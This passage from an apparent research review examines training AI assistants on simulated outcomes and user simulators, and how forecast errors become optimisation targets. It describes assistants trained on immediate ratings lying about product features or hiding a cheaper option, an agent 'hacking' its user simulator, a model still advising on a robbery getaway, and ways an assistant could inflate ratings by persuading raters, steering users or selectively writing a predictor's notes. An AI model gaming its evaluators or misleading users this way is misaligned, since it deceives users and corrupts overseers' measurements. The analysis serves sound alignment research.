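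The results are hard to explain unless the simulator had access to product facts. If it had only the customer's requirement and the letter of the chosen option, it might report that a television had 8K resolution half the time, whichever television the customer bought. An assistant that truthfully recommended option C would then get a satisfied customer in half the simulations, and so would one that lied about option B, so training on those ratings would not favor the truth. True utility went up, so the simulated outcomes must have been related to the real features. The simulator could also have drawn on the conversation, since a strong model might detect an evasive answer, but then its errors would depend on what the assistant wrote.

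The world model probably restated the product descriptions, with some mistakes and with guesses where a listing did not specify a feature. The smaller model's lower accuracy fits this. If so, the experiment mainly tests the effect of telling raters the truth after the decision. It shows that even simple facts are enough to reverse a strong incentive to deceive, which is useful evidence about ratings, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasting because nobody had to predict anything that was still undecided.

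For career advice, no table lists the job a user will have in a year. A world model would have to forecast it from past cases or general knowledge, as an outcome predictor does, and its errors could be large and similar for many users. The shop experiments also involve only one decision and one check, so they do not show how ratings would respond to a simulated year in which the user fails a test, changes course and moves to another city. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more accurate, but more capable assistants could also find subtler ways to influence a choice. Experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters cannot show which effect would be larger.

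For some tasks, a developer can replace the simulation with a real test. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants code to fit a curve to data. A rater may prefer a curve that passes through every point, without realising that it will predict new data poorly. If the developer runs both curves on new data before asking for the rating, the rater sees a real outcome and the developer doesn't need a world model. Simulation is most useful when such a test would take too long, but its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

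### The cheaper dishwasher

Liang and colleagues describe a case in which their own method failed. A customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and prefers the cheapest suitable model. Option A costs $950 and option B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. Option C costs $584, but its listing does not specify the racks. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight replied that A was the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought A and never learned that B also met it and cost $180 less.

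They describe this as withholding information, but the claim that only A was suitable is also false. By the scoring rule, the purchase has a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81, so the harm is small compared with the −1 for a dishwasher without the right racks. Partial hindsight can still reward this failure. The simulated customer finds out that A has adjustable racks, is satisfied, and gives a good rating, but cannot tell from the outcome that the assistant concealed a better option. They acknowledge that the method may still encourage an assistant to mislead customers about prices or hide them.

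Oracle hindsight would reveal the missing $180, because the rater would also see option B. Partial and oracle hindsight performed almost equally well in most of Liang and colleagues' results, so they conclude that the main problem in these tasks is people's mistaken predictions, not their limited view of the options. However, their main measure of utility depends mostly on whether the item has the required feature. What the rater learns about the alternatives would matter more in a task where all options are acceptable but some are much better.

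Users often can't tell from the outcome of career advice whether another option would have been better. A user who takes the bookkeeping course and finds a suitable job will probably be satisfied, even if the care course would have led to a better-paid job in half the time. To show the rater this difference, a developer would have to simulate the user's year on each of the three courses. That triples the number of forecasts, and two of them are for courses the user did not take, so the developer could never check them for that user.

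### Asking raters to look further ahead

A simpler approach, which needs no world model, is to ask raters to forecast the long-term consequences themselves. Raters still have the same information, so their answers remain foresight ratings. In the shopping study, a participant who believed that a television had 8K resolution would probably also have predicted lasting satisfaction with it. Asking for a forecast can help when raters already know enough but give too much weight to how pleasant a response is to read.

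Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tried this with posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involved giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. For each of two posts, a rater read four replies without knowing their source: the top-rated Reddit comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The rater ranked the replies first by overall effectiveness, then by how much they would help in the long run, assuming the person kept following the advice for several months and considering feasibility, motivation and lasting benefits.

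GPT-4o and GPT-5 both beat the Reddit comments on overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin on long-term benefit. The two models were about level on overall effectiveness. GPT-4o did better on long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 49 raters compared replies that a language model had edited, in some cases with guidance from the earlier raters' comments. The best version for overall effectiveness was a Reddit comment edited without that guidance, and the best for long-term benefit was a GPT-4o answer, also edited without it.

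The question therefore affects which reply wins, so training on one ranking may produce a different assistant than training on the other. The study does not show which ranking is more accurate, because nobody measured the benefit that the raters predicted. The wording also makes the prediction too easy by having raters imagine that the person follows the advice for months, when one of the main ways self-discipline advice fails is that people stop following it. Raters might also change their second ranking simply because they take a new question as a sign that the researchers expect a new answer.

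Some of the same researchers also examined whether assistants comfort people when they should challenge them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) classified replies to 1,280 Reddit posts by how comforting they were and by whether they were constructive, meaning that they supported a realistic view and the person's own decisions. Between 91% and 99.8% of replies from three leading models were both comforting and constructive, compared with 46% of the human replies. This fits the concern that training on immediate approval makes assistants reassuring, but tests of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training stages, complicate that explanation. Its share of such replies rose from 27% to 70% when it learned to imitate examples, and only to 78% after preference training.

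In one study, 178 people with advice-giving experience ranked six replies to each of four situations, once by what the person seeking advice would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting. Three of the replies came from models trained to imitate human advice. These models challenged people more often, but much of the challenge was harsh or cynical. Raters placed each of them above the original Olmo model in only 23–25% of immediate rankings and 25–26% of longer-term ones. Asking about the longer term hardly changed the result, so raters' preference for the original model was not simply a preference for comfort.

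Raters' answers to the two questions differed more for a later model. Kumar and colleagues first trained it on model-written replies that took a similar approach to a human reply, then used reinforcement learning with quality scores from another language model. In a study with 159 people, raters expected more longer-term help from this model than from the original, though their immediate preferences were close to even. They also thought its replies could do more harm. A ranking by expected benefit would have hidden that concern because it records only an order, not what raters fear might go wrong.

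Neither study trained a model directly on people's longer-term rankings. The 2026 experiments instead used a language model, Gemma, to score replies for tone, understanding, truthfulness, potential harm and unnecessary length. To test these scores, Kumar and colleagues had Gemma pick the best of 64 replies to the same post. Scores from a second model, Qwen, showed only 56% of the quality improvement that Gemma's did, and that share shrank as the number of candidates grew. The two models' scores agreed better during 250 steps of training on the quality score alone, with Gemma's average rising from 5.10 to 5.48 and Qwen's from 5.05 to 5.46. However, two language models can make the same mistakes about what good advice is, and the researchers describe their quality score as a training target that nobody has validated as a measure of welfare.

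## Simulated users and simulated societies

The simulated consequence in the shop experiments was a fact about a product, but many other consequences depend on how people respond. For example, whether career advice helps may depend on whether the user mentions a problem with childcare, misunderstands the timetable or gives up halfway through the conversation. A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the user. It receives the conversation so far, and usually a goal hidden from the assistant, and writes the user's next message. Developers can restart a simulated conversation from any point and run it many times, which they cannot do with a person.

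Developers usually build a user simulator by prompting an ordinary assistant model to play someone with a given goal and sometimes a personality, such as "impatient". They can also train a model on the users' side of recorded conversations to predict what a person would type next.

### Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated conversations to decide how good a single reply was. Their reward for a reply m, given the history h and the user's goal g, is

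reward(m) = E[R(h, m, simulated continuation | g)]

The average runs over the ways the conversation could continue, and R scores the whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final result with a reference answer. The length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. The judge is another language model that rates qualities such as how well the assistant engaged the user.

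Suppose a user can study only part-time but hasn't said so. The assistant can recommend a full-time programming course immediately or first ask how many hours the user has free. A rater who sees only the reply may prefer the recommendation, because the question contains no advice. Suppose also that four continuations of each reply are simulated, and the user ends up with a course they can attend in one of the four after the recommendation and in three after the question. If the length penalties are 0.1 and 0.2 and the judge's scores are 0.4 and 0.6, the reward is 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.55 for the recommendation and 0.75 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.15 for the question, so training makes the question more likely.

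A value critic estimates the same kind of quantity with a trained network, while CollabLLM simulates the conversation. Simulation takes more computing time, so Wu and colleagues limit the number of turns. In a document-editing task, they tried simulating one, two and three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally improved results, and all three versions did better than rewards based only on the immediate reply.

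In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini simulated users who wanted help with a document, a program or a maths problem, and the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, one trained version raised accuracy on the maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of working programs from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the documents' similarity to a target article from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. Its interactivity on documents, as rated by a language model, rose much more, from 62 to 92, but the training reward included a rating of the same kind, which makes this gain less impressive.

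Wu and colleagues also report that, in a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Training on simulated conversations can therefore bring benefits outside the simulation, at least those that people can judge by the end of a writing session.

This method is harder to use for delayed outcomes. The task score needs a reference answer, and nobody has one for career advice. A developer could write into the simulated user's hidden profile that bookkeeping is the right course, but the assistant would then learn to infer the developer's opinion. The simulated conversation also ends on the day of the advice. To simulate whether the user gets a job a year later, the simulator would have to play the teachers and employers as well.

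### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

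For each feature of behaviour, they compared its level among simulated customers, M, with its level among people, H:

similarity = 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 10% of people's messages and 30% of a simulator's contained a polite phrase, the similarity would be 200 × 10/40 = 50. Such features fall into four groups: communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The final index, from 0 to 100, averages the scores for these four groups with two others, which measure whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do.

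People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, gave complete information at the start, and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, whereas real people would push back. They also rated the agent too highly afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated its human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%.

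These differences mostly make the forecast too favourable. An easy simulated customer lets the agent succeed more often than it would with people, and a generous one rates the result too highly. More capable models have not solved this. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed agent on τ-bench with different customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With two small Qwen models that had no special training, its success rate was about 15 and 16 percentage points lower than with people.

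The inflation matters for training because easy simulated users help some replies more than others. If they always mention childcare in their first message, an assistant that never asks about it does as well as one that does, so training doesn't reward asking.

The human participants were also playing customers, because they were paid to act out written instructions. Someone who had really lost the price of a flight might behave differently. The index hides large differences between its parts. GPT-4o came closest to people in how often the agent succeeded, but scored only 31.5 for communication style.

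In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) looked for specific mistakes made by simulated users of coding agents. They replayed 89 recorded sessions of developers working with an agent, using a new agent and a simulated developer. Resending the recorded messages would not work, because a complaint about a premature change makes no sense if the new agent has not made that change. Their own simulator extracts what the developer wanted, what counted as success, and what prompted each request. After each step by the new agent, it checks which requests now apply.

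They compared it with three other designs. The goal-prompted simulator gets only the list of goals and criteria. SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. SWE-Together has the recorded messages and rules for when to send each one. A language model then labelled the errors in 178 replays per simulator:

| Simulator | Asks for something too early | Asks for work the developer never wanted | Lets the agent continue where the developer stepped in | Leaves out a request that still applies |
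|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The figures are shares of replays with at least one such error. Kim and colleagues built these simulators to evaluate agents and did not train any with them, but each error would probably distort training differently. If a simulated career changer states every constraint too early, the assistant has no need to ask questions. If the simulated user asks for extra work, the assistant learns to write longer plans than anyone needs. A simulated user who lets a mistake pass gives a good score to a full-time course that a real user would have objected to, and one who forgets a constraint lets the assistant ignore it.

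The simulator also seemed fairly convincing to the people it imitated. Sixteen users of coding agents read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as sounding partly like them, and 13% as not sounding like them. Some found the simulated messages too formal, or more insistent than they would have been.

### Resemblance and usefulness for training

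A user simulator can be judged by how closely it resembles people or by whether training with it produces a better assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) applied the second standard in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned (trained further) on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. After each simulated conversation of up to five turns, two language models scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal.

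Next, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant in 50.6% of choices, no detectable improvement (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58.1% of choices, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%.

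Scores in simulated conversations gave a different impression:

| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The second fine-tuned simulator learned from later conversations with other assistants, and no assistant trained with it. A developer who tested only with the role-player would see a gain of 20 points and no difference between the two trained assistants. Suh and colleagues propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper substitute for a study with people, and those tests ranked the assistants correctly. But they showed a gain of about 12 points for the assistant that people found no better. The same two judges scored both the training and this test,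 so the assistant may partly have learned what those judges score highly.

This result is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator and did please people more. CollabLLM had a larger assistant and a different simulator, and its reward included a comparison with a reference answer. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered. Suh and colleagues' participants judged each reply as soon as they read it, so the study relies on foresight ratings of usefulness.

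Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, the original assistant met 51.1% of the checklist items for good replies. Training with the plain role-player raised this to 53.6%. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's first message gave 56.6%, adding personality descriptions to the role-player's prompt gave 57.7%, and the fine-tuned simulator gave 61.5%. Using a newer and larger model for the role-player with personality descriptions brought no significant gain, while enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's score to 64.8%. WildBench draws on the same collection as the fine-tuning data, which may favour that simulator, but the study with people used separate writing tasks.

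A comparison with Zhou and colleagues' results suggests that a simulator can resemble people less and still be more useful for training. Suh and colleagues modeled their simulator on UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on WildChat. In the customer-service test, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 for overall resemblance to people, while GPT-4o, prompted to play the customer, scored 71.2. A developer who chose by that score would have rejected the type of simulator that later proved better for training. The evidence is indirect, because the two simulators differ in size and the tasks also differ. A model trained on open-ended chats has little practice at following a customer's instructions.

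SWE-WhatIf compares simulated replies with developers' real ones on the same tasks. A language model scored their similarity in content and style from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues also replayed every session with two agents, one instructed to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. If the simulator is useful, the agent that avoids those actions should complete more of the work or need fewer messages from the user.

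| Simulator | Similarity to real replies | How often the better-behaved agent won |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 25.6 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-Together's replies resembled the developers' much more closely than the goal-prompted simulator's did, but it was no better at distinguishing the two agents, and neither simulator's result differed significantly from chance. When the new agent departed from the recorded path, SWE-Together usually had no suitable message and told it to continue. SWE-WhatIf's replies were only slightly closer to the developers', but it clearly distinguished the agents (p = 0.001), which a simulator must do to be useful for training.

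MIMESIS aims to meet both standards. Phan and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, then on people's reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make it reproduce realistic behaviour, including 13 patterns that make a user harder to help, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. They then froze the simulator and trained one agent with it as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user.

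Nine other models then played the user across eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.46 to 4.55 points higher than the other agent with each of them, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. It did better even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of the model the other agent had trained with (31.10 against 26.85). Another method, which turns the simulator's private thoughts into advice for the agent during training, raised the average to 31.09. However, all nine users were simulated, and Suh and colleagues' results show that gains with unfamiliar simulators may not carry over to people.

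On a broad index of how well models simulate people, MIMESIS scored 65.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.1, a small difference despite the consistent gap between the agents. Their scores on the conversation part of the index were much further apart, at 75.1 and 56.7, so it matters which measure of resemblance a developer picks. The most lifelike simulator may also not be the best one for training. If only one real user in a hundred misreads a timetable, a faithful simulator will rarely give the assistant practice with that mistake, and one that makes it more often may be more useful.

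### An agent that overfitted to its simulator

A simulator's errors can also become more harmful as training goes on. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that handles customer requests by changing records in a database. They generated 20,000 tasks, each with a starting database, rules, a customer's request and the correct final database. The reward depends on how close the agent brings the database to the correct state, so no language model judges the result. The simulated user can still affect the result, because the agent needs information from the user to know which records to change.

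The experiment varied the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much its wording varies. At temperature T, a language model samples each possible next token with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's probability at T = 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, the more likely one has a probability of about 0.98 at T = 0.1. A simulator at low temperature therefore responds nearly the same way each time it is given the same situation.

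Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. During training, they tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and once with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

| | Simulator at T = 0.1 | Simulator at T = 1.0 |
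|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rose faster and reached a higher level | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stayed high throughout | No decline |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Rose, then fell; on retail tasks it peaked at about step 600–700 and then dropped sharply | Stable or improving, and finally higher than the other agent |

These scores are plotted as curves without printed values, so the exact size of the drop is not known. A developer who watched the training reward, or tested with the training simulator, would have chosen the agent trained at low temperature and kept training it after its performance with another user had begun to fall. The database check did not reveal the decline either, because it correctly recorded that the agent completed its tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the error was in the forecast of how users behave.

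Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking* and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable responses from the simulator. A career assistant might similarly find that "Is there anything else I should know?" makes a simulated user list every hidden constraint, while a real user might just say no. Training would then reward that question over the more specific ones that would have uncovered a real user's constraints.

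The experiment does not establish that this happened. The agent might instead have grown so used to one style of message that it handled others badly, without gaining any special hints. Evidence from the conversations could distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the test with it shows that the agent failed to generalise to another model but does not measure how it performs with people. But people probably differ from DeepSeek-V3.2 at least as much as GPT-4.1 does, so there is little reason to expect a better result with them.

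More varied sampling reduced the problem in this experiment, but all the variation came from one model. If DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly ever plays a user who gives a wrong date, raising its temperature to 1.0 will not make such users common. In LOGIGEN's main result, training raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's success on τ²-Bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both the training and the test. Using T = 1.0 in training should limit the resulting inflation of the score, but we can't tell from this result by how much.

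### From one user to a society

Even a perfect simulation of one user would miss effects that appear only when many people take the same advice. Suppose 60% of people who take a bookkeeping course get a job through it, and a city has 300 vacancies for bookkeepers a year. If an assistant sends 5,000 people there on the course, at most 6% of them can get one of those jobs. The 60% forecast for each person was reasonable given past records, but the assistant's advice changed the conditions it was based on.

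*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict an answer's wider effects on society with a language model. Given a request and a draft answer, the model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from each of those. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would occur within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. If the answer and each later event led to three new events, a four-level search would produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 events.

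The method ranks the predicted consequences by likelihood and severity and selects the most important. For each, a model names the groups it would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes their likely concerns. The assistant then rewrites its answer using this feedback. Developers can run this simulation for every question, or train the assistant to prefer the rewritten answers so that it no longer needs the simulation.

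Sun and colleagues made a test of 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to bad results if someone acted on the answer, on topics including education, work, communities and relationships. They report that the projections improved the identification of indirectly harmful requests by more than 20%. They also compared rewritten answers with those from three other methods on samples of 100 requests from existing safety tests. With a 13-billion-parameter model that lacked safety training, GPT-4o preferred their answers in 92–95% of comparisons on AdvBench, 76–83% on SafeRLHF and 52–61% on WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix contains long stories written to hide harmful requests, which the projections often failed to reveal.

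These results show that thinking about consequences led to answers that another model rated safer, but they provide little evidence about whether the predicted consequences would occur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 100 requests, and a language model drafted possible long-term harms for each one. Human annotators then checked whether the reasoning made sense and decided on the labels. The labels therefore reflect which harms seemed plausible to people who had just read a model's description of them. Because the set focuses on requests that could cause harm, a method that predicted harm for every request would probably also do well on it.

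The only comparison with real events uses one past case. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt in which an engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and changes the engine's behaviour during it, as Volkswagen's did in the "Dieselgate" scandal. The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The projected consequences included investigations and public outrage, and the revised answer advised against the idea. The researchers left out names and dates to keep the model from recalling the scandal, but the description is so specific that the model may have recalled it anyway. They also chose a case they knew had ended badly, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

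Sun and colleagues examined errors in the projected events. Of these errors, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event did not plausibly lead to the next, 16.2% were logical, and 1.4% were factual. These percentages do not measure how often the projections were wrong. Causal errors are serious for this method because every later event depends on the earlier links. Uncertainty also builds up even when each link is sound. If each of four events has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the last has only a 24% chance of happening through that chain. They acknowledge that their method does not model this uncertainty.

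The model that projects an answer's consequences also rates how severe each event would be and which groups matter most. The argument that it does not need to share human values, because it only predicts events and does not judge the answer, is therefore only partly true. A good prediction also does not guarantee a good answer. In one failure, a user planning to rob a shop asked how long his driver should wait. The model identified the people who would suffer, and the revised answer urged him to reconsider but still advised him on the waiting time.

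To test the forecasts properly, the researchers would need many past decisions, including ones that turned out well, and a model whose training data ended before the results were known. They could then count how often events rated "high" in likelihood happened. For career advice, they could check whether the model predicted which courses would produce more graduates than local employers could hire.

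## How a forecast error becomes a target

Testing a forecaster against past decisions shows a developer its average error. Training then favours the actions with the highest forecasts, and those forecasts tend to be too high even when the average error is zero.

### Selection without intent

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and argued that decision analysts paid too little attention to it. The option with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high, so it tends to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The inflated maximum in Q-learning has the same cause.

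Now suppose there are 100 options whose true values Y differ. Let Y and the forecast error e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecasts Ŷ = Y + e then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best-looking option has a forecast of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Its expected true value follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to reward models:

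E[Y | Ŷ] = E[Y] + (Ŷ − E[Ŷ]) × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e))

The true values and the forecast errors have equal variances here, so the option with the winning forecast of 3.5 is worth about half that on average, or 1.8. The errors of all 100 forecasts average 0, but the error of the winning forecast averages 1.8. If the forecaster is less accurate and its errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning forecast rises to an average of 5.6, while the average true value of the chosen option falls to 1.1.

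The best-looking option is still much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average, and considering more options keeps improving the choice. In this simple case, selection causes disappointment but no harm. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirm in a 2007 correction to some of their simulation results.

They propose adjusting each forecast towards the average by Bayesian methods, as the formula above does. This gives a realistic expectation, but it changes which option is chosen only if some forecasts are more reliable than others. For example, a forecast of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a forecast of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.0, so the second option is chosen.

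### When rare errors are very large

Suppose one option in 1,000 also gets an extra error of 10, perhaps because the forecaster misreads a certain phrase. Among 100 options, there is a 10% chance that at least one has this error, and the search almost always picks an option with the error if there is one. This lowers the expected true value of the choice from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 10,000 options, about ten have the error, so the search in effect picks the one of those ten with the highest forecast. Without such errors, the expected true value would be 2.7, but with them it is 1.1, which is lower than the 1.6 from searching only 100 options.

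A still larger search would eventually help again, because all the extra errors in this example have the same size. Errors have no maximum size if they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that takes a random option from those with a forecast above some threshold, and assume that errors and true values are independent. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of all options. If the errors have tails as light as those of a normal distribution and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

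El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the true goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. The dependence between true values and errors also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the error has a heavy tail and very large errors tend to occur with small true values, so selection drives the true value towards zero.

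Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. A policy that used the highest-scoring string found by an automated search 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues caution that the errors are probably not independent of the true values.

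A probability forecast can be wrong by at most 1, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail. They can still do harm, because true probabilities also lie between 0 and 1. An error can therefore be as large as the real difference between two options, and it may be largest for the worst option.

### From random advice to the forecast's favourite

Suppose a predictor is exactly right about two of the three courses and overrates the worst:

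| Course | True success rate | Forecast | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Care work | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Web programming | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

An assistant that recommends courses at random has a predicted success rate of 0.50 and a true one of 0.40. If training leads it to always recommend the course with the highest forecast, predicted success rises to 0.60 and true success falls to 0.30. The average error grows from 0.10 to 0.30, which more than offsets the fall in true success, so the developer sees only a 0.10 gain in predicted success.

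In this example, true success falls from the start of training, but more often it rises first. To illustrate this, we can add seven poor courses, whose true rate and forecast are both 0.10, and assume that training makes each course's probability proportional to exp(tŶ), where t measures how strongly training has favoured high forecasts.

| t | Predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
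| 5 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At first the assistant mostly learns to drop the seven poor courses, and the forecasts are right about those. Once they are rare, the main thing left to learn is to prefer web programming to bookkeeping, and there the forecasts are wrong. In general, a small increase in t changes average true success in proportion to

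Cov(Ŷ, Y), computed over the actions that the current policy takes

A test on past recommendations estimates this covariance for the policy that made them. The covariance can be positive for that policy and negative for a later one, even if no individual forecast changes.

Training can exploit an error only if the error persists. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that random reward noise with an average of zero leaves the policy gradient correct on average and at most adds variance, which shrinks as the number of simulated attempts grows. If a rater scores the programming course at 0.60 on a good day and 0 on a bad one, the average is the correct 0.30, and training still learns from it, but slowly. If a trained predictor outputs 0.60 whenever it reads the same case, the score is too high every time and the error doesn't average out.

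### Three ways to reach a favourable error

An assistant can raise its forecast without improving the outcome by persuading the rater, by steering the user, or by shaping what the forecaster reads. Let m be what the assistant tells the user, P(a | m) the chance that the user then takes course a, and w the information about the user that reaches the forecaster. The expected forecast is

Σₐ P(a | m) × f(a, m, w)

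where f is the forecast for a user who takes course a.

*Persuasion* works through m as an input to f. The forecaster is a rater who has heard the conversation, so the assistant can cause an error by praising the programming course, which can raise the rater's estimate from 0.60 to 0.90. *Steering* works through P(a | m). The assistant leaves every forecast unchanged and moves users towards the course that the forecaster already overrates. *Input shaping* works through w. If the assistant writes the notes that the predictor reads, it can record that a user has ten free hours a week and omit that the user dropped out of two earlier courses. This raises the forecasts without changing the courses or the users, even if every statement in the notes is true.

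When hindsight simulation uses an isolated simulator, which sees none of the conversation, m is no longer an input to f. The expected forecast becomes Σₐ P(a | m) × f(a, w). If w also contains nothing the assistant wrote, the values of f are fixed. In the example they are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60.

But the user's choice still depends on m through P(a | m). The assistant maximizes the expected forecast, at 0.60, by getting every user to take web programming, which gives a true success rate of 0.30. Isolation therefore stops the assistant from raising the forecast by persuading the rater, but not by steering users' choices. This is an inference from the definitions of foresight and hindsight value, not an experimental result. It also means the assistant can still benefit from dishonesty. Exaggerating a course to impress the rater gains it nothing, but exaggerating web programming still helps if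 that makes more users choose it.

### One model as both adviser and simulator

Developers can use the same language model to give advice and to simulate what follows. This worked in the shop experiments by Liang and colleagues, where the simulator probably only had to report a product feature. It is riskier when the simulator has to forecast an outcome that isn't settled yet. If the model's training data overstated the demand for programmers, the assistant will tend to recommend programming, and the simulator will then tend to simulate the user finding a job.

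Suppose one forecaster in the 100-option example picks the option with its highest forecast, 3.5, and that option's true value is 1.8. A second forecaster that is equally accurate but makes independent errors will rate the option at 1.8 on average. If the second forecaster makes the same errors as the first, it will also rate the option at 3.5. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, its average rating will be 2.7.

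A second forecaster that is independent at the start does not stay independent if the assistant then trains on its scores, because training favours whatever that forecaster overrates. LOGIGEN's agent overfitted to its simulated user even though a different model played that user. If the assistant and the simulator share weights that keep changing during training, an update that makes the simulated years more favourable would raise the reward even if the advice did not improve. The developer should therefore at least freeze the simulator's copy of the weights.

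### Forecasts that change what they predict

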